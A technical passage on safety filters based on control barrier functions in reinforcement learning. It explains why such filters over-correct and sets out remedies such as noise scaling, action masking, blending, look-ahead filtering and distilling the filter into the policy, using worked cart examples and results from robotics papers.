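The ordinary filter makes the smallest correction at the current step, even if this means larger corrections later. Suppose a cart is 1 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and its policy outputs zero acceleration. Braking immediately at 0.5 m/s² would stop it at the wall after 2 s. If its brakes can reach 2 m/s², a filter with a very high gain could make no correction until the gap is 0.25 m and then brake fully for 0.5 s. Both options change the speed by 1 m/s, but the squared correction, added up over time, is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for early braking and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for late braking.

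With late braking, the system reaches the wall sooner, after 1.25 s, so a larger total correction doesn't always mean a lower return. It does mean harsher motion and less room for model errors. Late braking appears in a log as a period without corrections followed by a run of large ones in the same direction.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* measures how much of this effort is avoidable in one task, a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles. The sum of squared corrections averaged 200.5 with the ordinary filter and 101.3 with a filter that also accounts for estimated future corrections. The drone reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs with both filters, so about half of the ordinary filter's correction effort was unnecessary in this task. In one run, the ordinary filter left the first command unchanged because it was permitted, and the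 drone later passed 6 cm from an obstacle. The other filter changed that command and kept the drone at least 21 cm away.

### Tests that separate the causes

Each test changes one setting and reruns the same trained policy from the same starting states. Retraining would let the policy adapt, making it hard to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the adaptation. The tests should be run in simulation, because a higher gain or a smaller margin can remove protection that the real system needs.

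The easiest test is to switch off the noise. In a simulation in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system had to follow a wave that just reached the safety limit. A learned filter intervened more while the proposed commands were noisy, and the system followed the wave almost perfectly once the noise stopped.

For the velocity-controlled cart with a gain of 1 per second and noise of σ = 0.2 m/s, the result depends on what the policy has learned:

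- If the policy aims at x = 0.95, the corrections near the wall stop. Noise was causing them directly.
- If the policy has learned to aim behind the wall, at 1.069, the filter corrects every step. The policy itself proposes too much. The test can't determine whether it learned this because of noise during training, which would require retraining with less noise.
- If the policy approaches at 0.5 m/s and slows down for 0.95, the corrections on the way remain until one raises the gain, so the low gain was causing them.

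The noise should stay off for the other tests. In the time-step test, the gain α, measured per second, has to stay the same, so a filter that uses the discrete condition needs a smaller γ, since γ = αΔt.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the noise off | Corrections stop | Exploration noise |
| | Corrections continue or become more frequent | The policy's own proposals exceed the limit; continue with the other tests |
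| Shorten the time step | Reversals shrink, or begin closer to the boundary | Sampling |
| | The same loop repeats with the same period in seconds | Limit cycle |
| Raise the gain, to at most 1/Δt | Corrections far from the boundary stop and the return rises, without violations | Gain too low |
| | Corrections start later but become larger | Short-sighted filter |
| | Violations appear | Error in the barrier or the model |
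| Shrink the margin | The system settles closer to the boundary and the return rises, without violations | Margin too large |
| | Violations appear | The margin was needed |
| Change the starting point | The system stops only on one exact line of approach | Unstable resting point |
| | The system stops at the same place from many starts | Stable resting point |

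## Reducing over-correction while keeping the guarantee

A designer can reduce over-correction by changing the policy or its noise without weakening the guarantee, because the filter still checks every action afterwards. The designer can also change the filter's objective, as long as the barrier condition remains a hard constraint. Changing the gain, the margin or the safe set can also help, but the designer then has to check again that K(x) always contains an action the actuators can execute.

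### Less noise near the boundary

If the corrections stop when the noise is off, the simplest remedy is to reduce the noise where it causes them. One way is to set σ = κh, capped far from the boundary, where κ is a constant in units of "per second". When the cart's mean command is zero, as it is at a resting place, the limit αh is α/κ standard deviations away, whatever the distance to the wall. The filter therefore corrects about 16% of proposals there if κ equals the gain α, and 2.3% if κ is half the gain.

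The table shows the earlier cart calculation redone with this rule. The policy's target is x = 0.95, the gain is 1 per second, and the controller updates ten times a second.

| Noise σ (m/s) | σ at x = 0.95 | Steps corrected | Mean position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 everywhere | 0.2 | 40% | 0.893 |
| 2h, at most 0.2 | 0.1 | 38% | 0.90 |
| h, at most 0.2 | 0.05 | 18% | 0.944 |
| h/2, at most 0.2 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 0.950 |

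Noise of 2h hardly helps, because it returns to its full 0.2 m/s just 10 cm from the wall, where the cart hovers. Noise of h also removes most of the incentive to aim behind the wall, because the policy now has to aim at about 0.955 instead of 1.069 to average 0.95.

Too little noise slows or stops learning near the boundary. The learner must estimate how the return changes with the command, and, all else equal, the variance of that estimate after N samples is proportional to 1/(Nσ²). Reducing σ from 0.2 to 0.025 m/s therefore requires 64 times as many samples for the same accuracy. At the wall, σ is zero, so the learner gets no information. A floor on σ, such as 0.02 m/s, prevents this but causes a few more corrections.

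The rule should also apply from the start of training. If the designer switches to noise of h/2 after a policy has already learned to aim at 1.069, only 0.3% of its proposals at x = 0.95 fall below the limit. Because of action aliasing, the policy then gets almost no information that could correct its aim.

*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) uses a related rule to tune the heat pump of an electric vehicle. The learner chooses a temperature setpoint, and the refrigerant pressure must stay below 21 bar. Each step towards the limit has size ε/B, where ε is a constant and B is a barrier function of the older type, which grows as the pressure nears the limit. With the paper's settings, the step shrinks to about 0.2 °C by the time the pressure is 1 bar below the limit, where exploration stops.

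In simulation, the method stayed within the limit and came within 1.25% of the best setpoint. It needed 28% less experiment time than random exploration, although at least part of that saving came from a separate rule for choosing informative setpoints. Garg and colleagues warn that a small ε slows learning and a large one can cause violations. No filter checks the setpoints their method chooses, so safety depends on tuning ε. The problem is also much easier than continuous control because each setpoint has no effect on later ones.

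### Sampling only permitted actions

Another option is to draw the action from K(x) in the first place, so that the filter has nothing to correct. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, truncate the policy's distribution to the permitted set:

π_K(u|x) = π(u|x) / π(K(x)|x) for u in K(x), and 0 elsewhere.

The denominator is the probability that an ordinary draw lands in K(x). The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to redraw until an action lands in K(x).

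Redrawing with a fixed σ makes the cart's over-correction worse. With σ = 0.2 m/s and an aim of 0.95, the intervention rate is zero by definition, but the mean position falls to 0.821, compared with 0.893 with the ordinary filter. To average 0.95, the policy would have to aim about 70 cm beyond the wall, and then only about one draw in 5,000 would pass. An intervention rate of zero therefore does not show that over-correction has gone. Here too, σ has to shrink near the boundary.

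In their experiments, Suttle and colleagues avoid redrawing by fitting the range of a Beta distribution to the permitted interval. For a cart at x = 0.95 with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the range would be −0.5 to 0.05 m/s. The policy can then learn a narrow distribution around zero without putting any probability beyond the limit.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, map the policy's output onto the permitted set instead, which they call action masking. Their ray mask moves each action along the line from the centre of the permitted set, in proportion to how far the set extends in that direction:

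u = c + [λ_K(u₀)/λ_U(u₀)] · (u₀ − c).

Here u₀ is the policy's output, c is the centre of K(x), and λ_K and λ_U are the distances from c to the edges of K(x) and of the full action range. Different outputs always give different actions, so there is no aliasing. The gradient of the log-probability is also the same as for the unmasked policy, so the learning algorithm needs little change.

Their generator mask applies a linear map u = c + Gz to an output z whose components lie between −1 and 1. If z has covariance Σ, the action has covariance GΣGᵀ, so the noise shrinks as the permitted set does. But the map can describe only sets symmetric about their centre. A box of actions with one corner cut off by a barrier constraint is not symmetric, so the designer has to fit a symmetric set inside it, which excludes some permitted actions.

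For the cart, both masks reduce to rescaling an interval. The cart may always reverse, so the permitted interval stays at least 0.5 m/s wide, and at x = 0.95 rescaling reduces noise of 0.2 m/s only to 0.11 m/s. If the software clips a Gaussian output to the range −1 to 1, 32% of outputs are clipped when the policy holds the cart still at that position, and they pile up at the limit again. A mask therefore also needs a policy with a bounded output distribution.

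Truncation needs a corrected gradient:

∇log π_K(u|x) = ∇log π(u|x) − ∇log π(K(x)|x).

Suttle and colleagues estimate the last term by sampling. Stolz and colleagues, whose third mask also truncates the distribution, drop the term because it is too hard to compute for their sets. Dropping it can bias learning. For the cart at d = 0.25 and σ = 0.2, if an error in the critic makes every advantage 0.1 too high, the update pushes the mean away from the wall by 0.32 per step on average, whereas with the full gradient that average is zero.

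On four simulated tasks, PPO with each of the three masks reached higher final rewards and converged faster than PPO without a mask. Stolz and colleagues also compared masking with a method that replaces each rejected action with a random permitted one. They did not compare it with a nearest-action filter, so their results don't show whether a designer should prefer masking or such a filter.

By the theorem of Oh and colleagues, a learning algorithm keeps its convergence guarantees when its actions are corrected after sampling, provided the filter is fixed and counts as part of the environment. Suttle and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that such correction destroys any convergence guarantee. The convergence proof of Suttle and colleagues assumes that the volume of K(x) never falls below some positive number, and weak actuators break this assumption. With the braking barrier, full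 braking is the only permitted action at the boundary, so K(x) is a single point with zero volume and redrawing would never end.

Sampling from K(x) satisfies the constraint by construction if the software can compute K(x) exactly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that the computation must be efficient and the resulting set large enough to be useful. With several components and several barriers, computing such a set is harder than finding the nearest action.

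### Blending with a fallback policy

Some safety systems replace a rejected action entirely, by switching to a fallback policy. Blending replaces the switch with a gradual transition. As described earlier, the executed action is (1 − λ)u_prop + λu_safe, which also multiplies the noise by 1 − λ. In AutoSafe, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, the weight is

λ = (e^{p(1−m)} − 1)/(e^p − 1).

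Here m is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary. A larger sharpness p makes the fallback take over later. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.18 for p = 3 and 0.05 for p = 6. A small network, trained together with the policy, outputs p for each state.

Cao and colleagues derive the shape of this formula from a limit on risk. Let μ_m and σ_m be the mean and standard deviation of the amount by which a proposal clears the safety condition, and let m_safe be the amount by which the fallback clears it. For a tolerated risk with normal quantile β, the smallest sufficient weight is approximately

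λ* = (βσ_m − μ_m)/(m_safe − μ_m + βσ_m),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. At x = 0.95, with the usual policy, σ = 0.2 and stopping as the fallback, a 5% risk requires λ* = 0.85. This reduces the noise to 0.03 m/s and leaves the average command at zero. For the cart, blending is then simply another way of making the noise depend on the state.

The fallback matters more if it does something other than stop. Suppose it reverses at the cart's top speed of 0.5 m/s, and m is the distance to the wall in metres. The policy can cancel the fallback's command only where λ is at most 0.5, so it can hold the cart no closer to the wall than 21 cm with p = 3 and 12 cm with p = 6. Reaching x = 0.95 would take a p of about 14. Blending can therefore also cause over-correction, especially with weak actuators.

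The table gives average return and number of violations over five training runs. The switching method uses the same kind of fallback and monitor as AutoSafe.

| Task | Switch to fallback | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 384.5 / 0 | 448.2 / 43.8 | 477.7 / 0 |
| Glucose control | −124.0 / 0 | −143.4 / 13.4 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 / 50 | 132.4 / 877 | 740.8 / 0 |
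| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 12.9 / 17,502 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe's clearest gain is on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the difference between AutoSafe and switching is much smaller than the variation between runs, and on glucose control switching did slightly better. The barrier filter's violations suggest that its barrier or model was invalid on these tasks, so the table provides little evidence about how blending compares with a valid barrier filter.

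A separate CartPole test shows more directly how switching affects learning. The fallback steered the cart to the centre of the track, while the task rewarded a position 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. With switching, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps for the 0.1 and 0.2 m targets, and the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the weight on the fallback kept falling. Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart-pole system at 50 updates a second, in three runs, and it relied less on the fallback over time.

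The blended action may not meet the barrier condition. AutoSafe therefore sets λ to 1 when its monitor detects an imminent violation, so the guarantee depends on the fallback and the monitor. These were imperfect on the quadrotor, where switching allowed 50 violations. AutoSafe had none, but that is an experimental result rather than a proof. A designer with a valid barrier can keep the original guarantee by applying the barrier filter after the blend.

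### Filters that look ahead

If the filter intervenes late and hard, or chatters because the policy keeps driving back to the boundary, it can take later corrections into account. In 2023, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with a predictive filter. The ordinary version minimises only the first correction in the trajectory it plans. Theirs minimises a weighted sum over the next M steps:

Σ w(j)‖policy(x_j) − u_j‖², for j = 0 to M − 1.

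The filter uses the model to simulate what the policy would do at later steps. Corrections j steps ahead were weighted by 0.85^j, so one ten steps ahead counted about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

The cart in the earlier example is 1 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, with brakes that can decelerate it at 2 m/s². A filter that waits as long as possible starts braking after 0.75 s. At ten updates a second, a sum over ten steps includes that braking from the first update, so the filter can brake earlier and more gently. A sum over two steps would not include it until shortly before the cart had to brake.

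On a real drone, the ten-step version reduced the swings near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm and the rate of change of the commands by 80%. It also made more corrections, though smaller ones. Penalising changes in the command instead reduced the rate of change by only 48% and resulted in 299 corrections, compared with 194 for the ten-step filter, because it also smoothed commands that were already safe.

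The safety constraints are the same for every M, so the longer sum doesn't affect the guarantee. The guarantee requires a true bound on the model error, and each plan must end in a set where a known controller can keep the system safe. For the drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the largest error they had measured as the bound, which a new flight could exceed. In simulation, solving the problem took about 7% longer with two steps and 60% longer with ten. The designer must also be able to query the policy at simulated states, so the policy can't be a human operator.

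The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) doesn't plan ahead at every step. A neural network W(x) estimates the smallest total of squared corrections that the system will need from state x onwards while meeting the barrier condition. The filter then solves

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² + (λ/2)δ²

subject to u ∈ K(x), δ ≥ 0 and W(x_next) − W(x) + ‖u − u_prop‖² ≤ η + δ.

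The left-hand side of the last condition is the present correction plus the change in expected future corrections. With a perfect W, it is zero for the best action and positive for any other. The constant η is a tolerance, and the slack δ relaxes only this condition. The barrier condition has no slack, so a badly trained W can lead to wasted effort but can't make the system leave the safe set.

The condition for beating the ordinary filter follows from adding up the last constraint over N steps. The intermediate values of W cancel, which leaves

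J_new ≤ W(x₀) − W(x_N) + Nη + Σδ,

where J_new is the new filter's total of squared corrections and x_N is the state in which its run ends. If the ordinary filter's total from the same start is greater than the right-hand side, the new filter is certain to have done better. One can check this only after running both, and the new filter may still win when the condition fails. In one example, the bound was 100.7, the new filter's total was 93.6 and the ordinary filter's was 218.0.

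The average saving ranged from 49% to 51% across three separately trained networks. With the main network, the learned filter had the lower total from all 100 starting states. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead saved 58% but took an average of 25 ms per step, compared with 3.3 ms for the learned filter and 0.3 ms for the ordinary one. The learned filter's slowest step took 38 ms, which matters for a controller with a fixed deadline.

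All these runs used the same two obstacles and the same fixed, noise-free policy. W is specific to that policy and becomes outdated whenever training changes the policy, so the method suits a finished policy better than one still in training. The study also measures corrections rather than task performance, except for recording that every run reached the goal.

### Raising or adapting the gain

If the corrections start far from the boundary, the gain is probably too low. Raising it has very little downside and also reduces the effect of noise. With a gain of 5 per second and noise of σ = h, the limit at x = 0.95 is five standard deviations above the cart's mean command, so corrections almost never happen.

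Long time steps and weak actuators both limit the gain. For the velocity-controlled cart, the maximum gain is 1/Δt, which is 10 per second at ten updates a second and 2 per second at two updates a second. For the acceleration-controlled cart with a high-order barrier, α₁ can be at most a/v_max, the maximum braking deceleration divided by the top speed. At a top speed of 0.5 m/s, this is 4 per second with brakes of 2 m/s² and 1 per second with brakes of 0.5 m/s². When the brakes limit the gain, changing the barrier works better than changing the gain. With the weaker brakes and a gap of 0.25 m, the high-order barrier allows a speed of 0.25 m/s, while the braking barrier allows 0.5 m/s.

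The gain doesn't have to be constant. If the discrete condition holds with a different γ at each step, then

h_k ≥ (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ₁)…(1 − γ_{k−1}) h₀,

which is never negative as long as every γ is between 0 and 1 and h₀ is nonnegative. A rule or even a neural network can therefore choose γ from the state, provided that K(x) still contains an action. A sensible rule might use a high gain where the model is accurate and a lower one elsewhere.

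Training the gain for reward alone is riskier, because a higher gain gives the policy more freedom, so training tends to raise it. In AutoSafe, for example, training raised the sharpness p as the task's target moved away from the fallback's. Safety then depends mostly on the gain's upper limit, which has to account for model errors as well as sampling.

With a high-order barrier, α₁ should not fall during a run. At a gap of 0.2 m and a speed of 0.8 m/s, the cart is inside the guaranteed set with α₁ = 5 and outside it with α₁ = 2. Lowering α₁ from 5 to 2 in that state would remove the guarantee, even though the cart's gap and speed hadn't changed. α₂ can change freely because it doesn't affect which states belong to the set.

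### Larger safe sets and smaller margins

A filter can also over-correct because the designer could verify only a small safe set. Extra backup policies can enlarge that set, as in Rabiee and Safari's method. In *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) start from a small set known to be valid and add every state from which the system can reach it within k steps without breaking the constraint. They prove that each resulting set is valid and that the sets never shrink as k grows.

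For the cart, the small set could consist of states in which it stands still. With brakes that slow the cart at 2 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, k = 5 adds states with speeds up to 1 m/s, and k = 10 adds states with speeds up to 2 m/s, provided the cart has enough room to stop. Weaker brakes need more steps to stop the cart from the same speed, and no number of steps can add a state from which the brakes can't stop it in time.

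The larger sets are usually too complex to store exactly, so He and colleagues train a network to approximate them. To allow for the network's errors, they either tighten the constraint or require that some action can always move the system inwards by a fixed amount. The braking barrier doesn't meet the second requirement, because full braking only holds h constant. A designer could meet it by assuming brakes of 1.8 m/s² instead of 2, which lowers the permitted speed at a gap of 1 m from 2 to 1.9 m/s. The proof by He and colleagues requires a sufficiently accurate network, and most of their results assume a known model.

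If the system settles at h = ρ/γ, the margin is keeping it away from the boundary. Since γ = αΔt, this distance equals (ρ/Δt)/α, the model error per second divided by the gain. Shorter time steps therefore don't reduce the distance if the error per step shrinks only in proportion. Halving the error with a better model halves the distance, and so does doubling the gain. With weak actuators, even a small margin can leave K(x) empty at the boundary.

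Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, relax a filter automatically as the model improves. They train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement between the models' predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Using only simulations from these models, they train a filter to avoid failures and uncertain regions while rejecting as few actions as possible. The policy then collects data with the filter in place. As this data brings the models' predictions into closer agreement, the next filter can allow more actions.

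On CartPole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established safe-learning methods. It doesn't guarantee that no failures occur, because the models can be wrong even where their estimated uncertainty is low. Each new filter also changes how the system responds to the policy's actions, and Eisele and colleagues retrain both the filter and the policy from scratch in every round. With a hand-designed barrier, a designer can be more cautious by collecting data with the current margin, computing a new error bound, and reducing ρ only between training runs.

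### An order for trying the remedies

| Order | Remedy | Use it when | Retrain the policy? | The constraint still holds if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Raise the gain | Corrections start far from the boundary | Not to test it | The gain respects the time step and the actuators |
| 2 | Reduce the margin | The system settles at h = ρ/γ | Not to test it | ρ still bounds the model error |
| 3 | Scale the noise with h | Corrections stop when the noise is off | Yes | The filter comes after the noise |
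| 4 | Penalise corrections | Proposals stay beyond the limit without noise | Yes | The filter stays in place |
| 5 | Look ahead | Corrections come late and are large | No | The barrier condition has no slack |
| 6 | Enlarge the safe set, sample from K(x) or blend | The simpler remedies are not enough | Usually | The new set, sampler or final filter passes its own checks |

Before any of these, the designer should fix an invalid barrier or chattering caused by sampling, because a low gain or a large margin may be masking the fault. The designer should then tune the gain and the margin, because they are single numbers that can be tested in simulation within hours and because they set the limit the policy learns to respect. A noise schedule or a penalty tuned for a gain of 1 is wrong for a gain of 5, so tuning the barrier last would mean training twice. Noise comes before penalties because a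 noisy policy can avoid penalties only by keeping away from the boundary, and the cart calculation showed how much that can reduce the return. A learned cost of future corrections depends on both the barrier and the policy, so the designer should add it only once both are final.

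## Deciding whether the filter stays at deployment

The remedies in the previous section all keep some check on the policy's actions. A designer can also train with a filter and then remove it, relying on the policy to satisfy the constraint by itself. This gives up the guarantee, because nothing then checks the policy's actions in states that training didn't cover.

There can still be good reasons to remove the filter. It needs the value and gradient of h at every step, which requires an estimate of the obstacle's position. If that estimate is noisy, the filter may correct the wrong actions. In a team of robots, a central filter also needs every robot's state and proposed action.

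### Training with a filter and a barrier reward

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for policies that will run without a filter. During training, the closed-form filter corrects every action, and the reward includes an extra term. For a robot that follows velocity commands, the term is

r_cbf = min(L_g h u_prop + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u_prop − u_exec‖²/σ_r²) − 1,

where σ_r is a constant that sets the scale of the corrections. The first part is zero if the proposal meets the barrier condition, and otherwise equals minus the shortfall. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows. Like the penalties discussed earlier, this term counteracts action aliasing.

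In their navigation task, σ_r is 0.5 m/s and the term has a weight of 100. If the cart proposed 0.5 m/s where the limit is 0.2 m/s, the term would be about −0.6, giving a penalty of about 60, three times the largest reward the robot can get in one step for progress towards its goal.

The task was to reach a goal in a square area with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four variants and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

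| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The filter-only policy works as well as any other while the filter is on, but its success rate falls by 60 percentage points when the filter is removed. It then does worse than the policy trained with neither, which experienced collisions in training, whereas the filter-only policy never had to avoid anything by itself. A designer who may want to remove the filter later therefore has to plan for its removal during training.

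The barrier reward prevents most of this drop, but removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward still raises the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. If the filter stays, the barrier reward hardly changes the success rate.

Training with the filter also did little to improve the policy's success rate once the filter was removed. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is within the sampling error for 1,000 runs. The filter mainly helped training, which converged faster and without violations. It may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances added to the robot's velocity, the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward reached the goal in 91.7% of unfiltered runs, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the barrier reward alone. Yang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs,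 so this four-point difference is only weak evidence.

They then used the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, without a filter. For avoiding obstacles, the barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a camera located and the software treated as a cylinder. The robot changed its own velocity to avoid a collision even when the operator's command would have caused one. For climbing stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 cm high, two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors, and steps 30 cm high. On the 30 cm steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the barrier terms.

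The filter could not have stayed on for the stairs, because it needed the distance to the riser. The simulator supplied that distance during training, but the deployed robot had no terrain sensor and judged the steps from its own joints and motion. The case for removing the filter is weaker for the obstacles, because the robot did locate them and the filter's closed form takes almost no computation. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use on real hardware, but the policy acts on the same noisy estimates. They don't report how many trials the humanoid ran, so these tests show that an unfiltered policy can work on a real robot, but not how often it fails.

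### Fading the filter out during training

Another approach is to weaken the filter gradually, so that the policy takes over while it is still learning. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a constant filter and with a barrier reward alone. A simulated wheeled robot drove at 0.2 m/s in an arena 1.5 m across, with one obstacle and one goal in random positions. The policy controlled only how fast the robot turned. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle. A collision didn't end the run, so a robot that stayed in contact with the obstacle could keep losing points.

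The fading version executed a weighted average near the obstacle,

u = βu_cbf + (1 − β)u_prop,

where u_cbf is the filter's action and β falls steadily to zero over five million training steps. (The paper gives β a starting value of 0, but the method makes sense only if it starts at 1.) Guerrier and colleagues trained ten policies with each method, using SAC, and tested them with and without the filter.

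| Training method | With the filter | Without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SAC | Doesn't reach the goal | Doesn't reach the goal, sometimes hits the obstacle |
| Constant filter | Reaches the goal | Drives through the obstacle |
| Barrier reward alone | Doesn't reach the goal | Learns neither part of the task |
| Fading filter | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal and avoids the obstacle |

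The critic trained with the constant filter gave high values to positions inside the obstacle, because it had no data from there and the goal was often on the other side. The critic trained with the fading filter looked almost the same after a million steps, but by the end of training it gave those positions negative values. The policy had thus learned to reach the goal before it learned to avoid the obstacle. It had also learned to drive out after a collision, which a policy trained with a constant filter never practises.

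The barrier reward alone failed here, whereas Yang and colleagues report 91.9%, probably because the rest of the reward was different. Their robot earned points for any progress, while this one earned nothing until it reached the goal and could lose a great deal on the way through repeated collision penalties. Plain SAC failed in the same way without any barrier reward, which also suggests that the sparse reward and collision penalties were to blame. A simpler explanation may be a sign error. The barrier reward is described in the paper as a penalty but printed with a positive sign, and if the code had the same sign, it would have rewarded the policy for disagreeing with the filter. Either way, one can't count on a barrier reward to replace the filter during training, though this result doesn't show that barrier rewards generally fail.

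When the filter fades, the policy learns about the obstacle by hitting it, which the constant filter avoids, so the later part of training belongs in a simulator. The convergence result of Oh and colleagues doesn't apply to fading because it requires a fixed filter. The evidence is limited to one obstacle and a slow robot. On a real four-wheeled robot, ten runs with one policy from each method closely matched the simulation.

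### When a filter stays on and collisions remain

Kim simulated a robot that follows velocity commands exactly and had to cross an area with 10 to 20 moving obstacles. Kim trained a base policy and a second policy with an additional barrier reward modelled on CBF-RL, then tested each with and without the same barrier filter, in 500 runs per setting. The second policy was trained without a filter, so this isn't a test of the full CBF-RL method. The table gives success rates with 20 obstacles. Every failed run ended in a collision.

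| Policy | Without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 80.6% | 89.2% |
| With barrier reward | 84.4% | 90.2% |

Adding the filter to the base policy prevented almost half of its collisions. The barrier reward alone prevented about a fifth, but that 3.8-point gain is less than twice its sampling error of about 2.4 points. With the filter on, the barrier reward made no measurable difference.

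But about one run in ten still ended in a collision with the filter on. The obstacles move, so the rate of change of h includes a term that the robot can't control:

ḣ = L_g h u + ∂h/∂t.

Standing still is therefore no longer always safe, and two obstacles can impose conditions that no action satisfies. Suppose the robot is exactly between two obstacles, 0.3 m from each, and both approach it at 0.5 m/s. With a gain of 1 per second, each distance may shrink by at most 0.3 m/s, so the robot would have to retreat from both obstacles at 0.2 m/s, which is impossible. Moving sideways doesn't help, because at first it has no effect on either distance. The program therefore has no solution, even if the robot is fast enough to slip out sideways.

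Kim lists such conflicts between constraints as one likely cause, along with limits on the robot's speed, the 0.1 s between updates, model errors and numerical tolerances. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Each violates the theorem's assumptions, so the filter was useful in this crowd but didn't carry the theorem's guarantee. A designer can then decide whether to keep a filter by testing the policy with and without it and comparing collision rates.

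### Distilling the filter into the policy

A more direct way to prepare a policy for deployment without a filter is to train it to copy the filter's actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) removes the filter because of the size of the robot team. The filter solves one central program that has to keep every pair of robots apart, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of robots. For 20 robots, solving it took 16.9 ms of each 50 ms control period, not counting the time to collect data from all the robots. The trained policy took 0.6 ms per robot and used only what each robot could sense nearby.

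The filter stays on during training, so the data contain few states close to a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generate synthetic states in which robots are close to each other, to walls or to obstacles. They compute the filter's action in each state and train the policy to reproduce it. The policy also learns from the recorded runs, using a method that estimates values only for actions the robots executed. This avoids the errors that aliasing causes elsewhere.

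Their analysis shows how copying errors affect safety. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action misses the barrier condition. It is at most ‖L_g h‖ times the distance between the policy's action and the filter's, provided the filter's own action meets the condition. For robots that follow velocity commands, and for barriers based on distance,

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h(now) − Δt·ν.

The shortfall ν therefore acts like slack in the barrier condition. If ν never exceeds ν̄, a robot that starts in the safe set always has h ≥ −ν̄/α, however long it runs. For the cart that learned to aim behind the wall, ν is 0.069 m/s without noise, so with a gain α of 1 per second the bound lies 6.9 cm past the wall. If the wall were only a painted line, the cart would stop exactly at that bound, at x = 1.069.

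A margin can absorb such errors. With their gain of 3 per second and a margin of 7.5 cm around obstacles, no collision with an obstacle occurs as long as ν stays below 0.225 m/s. But nobody can check ν in every state that the robots will visit. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of a collision with a given obstacle or robot at any one step:

P(collision) ≤ C·E[ν²]/(αρ)².

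Here ρ is the margin, and E[ν²] is averaged over the states used for copying. The constant C is an upper bound on how much more often the deployed robots visit any kind of state than training sampled it. This is the critical assumption, because a policy that drifts into unfamiliar states makes C large.

The bound is too loose to certify a policy. For five robots among four obstacles, the root-mean-square of ν was 0.05 m/s. With the measured values of C, the bound is roughly 4% to 6% per step. Summed over a run, it exceeds 100% after little more than a second, but only 0.7% of the runs ended in a collision. The formula is more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 sets of velocity-controlled robots, policies with smaller copying errors tended to have fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For robots with momentum, an extra term for the time step can use up most of the margin,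 so the paper relies on tests for those robots.

In those tests, the copying greatly reduced collisions. Three simulated robots with momentum had to cross an area with four obstacles, without a filter. Robots using policies trained behind the filter with SAC collided in 98.3% of runs. Learning only from executed actions reduced this to 8.0%, and adding copying to either method reduced it to zero. With 16 robots, more than in training, there were collisions in every run for both methods without copying, and in 7% to 13% of runs with it.

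Gadipudi and colleagues also tested a version of CBF-RL on these tasks. It did about as well as their method with one velocity-controlled robot, but with three robots that had momentum it led to collisions in 23% to 67% of runs. With four obstacles it also reached few goals, even with the filter on. They explain that the barrier reward penalises approaching any constraint, and in a crowded crossing every route approaches one. Their version used SAC instead of PPO, so these results may understate what CBF-RL can do.

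### Keeping a learned filter

If the machine can't compute h at deployment, the designer can also train a second network to imitate the filter and deploy that network instead. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheeled robot with a single camera in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. In simulation, a barrier filter with access to exact positions supplied the correct actions, and the network learned to reproduce them from three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed action.

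On the real robot, 51 of 90 runs without a filter ended in a collision with a person or an object, compared with 19 of 90 with the learned filter. The filter ran in 9.2 ms on the robot's own computer and worked with three different navigation policies. Timeouts rose from two to nine, which Yoo and colleagues attribute to the filter slowing the robot in crowded places.

A learned filter cannot guarantee that the policy stays within its constraints, because the network can output an action outside K(x). In simulation, 8.5% of runs ended in a collision even with the barrier filter it was trained to copy. That barrier filter had access to a person's position only if the person had been in view recently, and it had to estimate where they went next. Still, preventing more than half of the collisions is a large benefit for a policy that would otherwise run with no check.

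### An acceptance test

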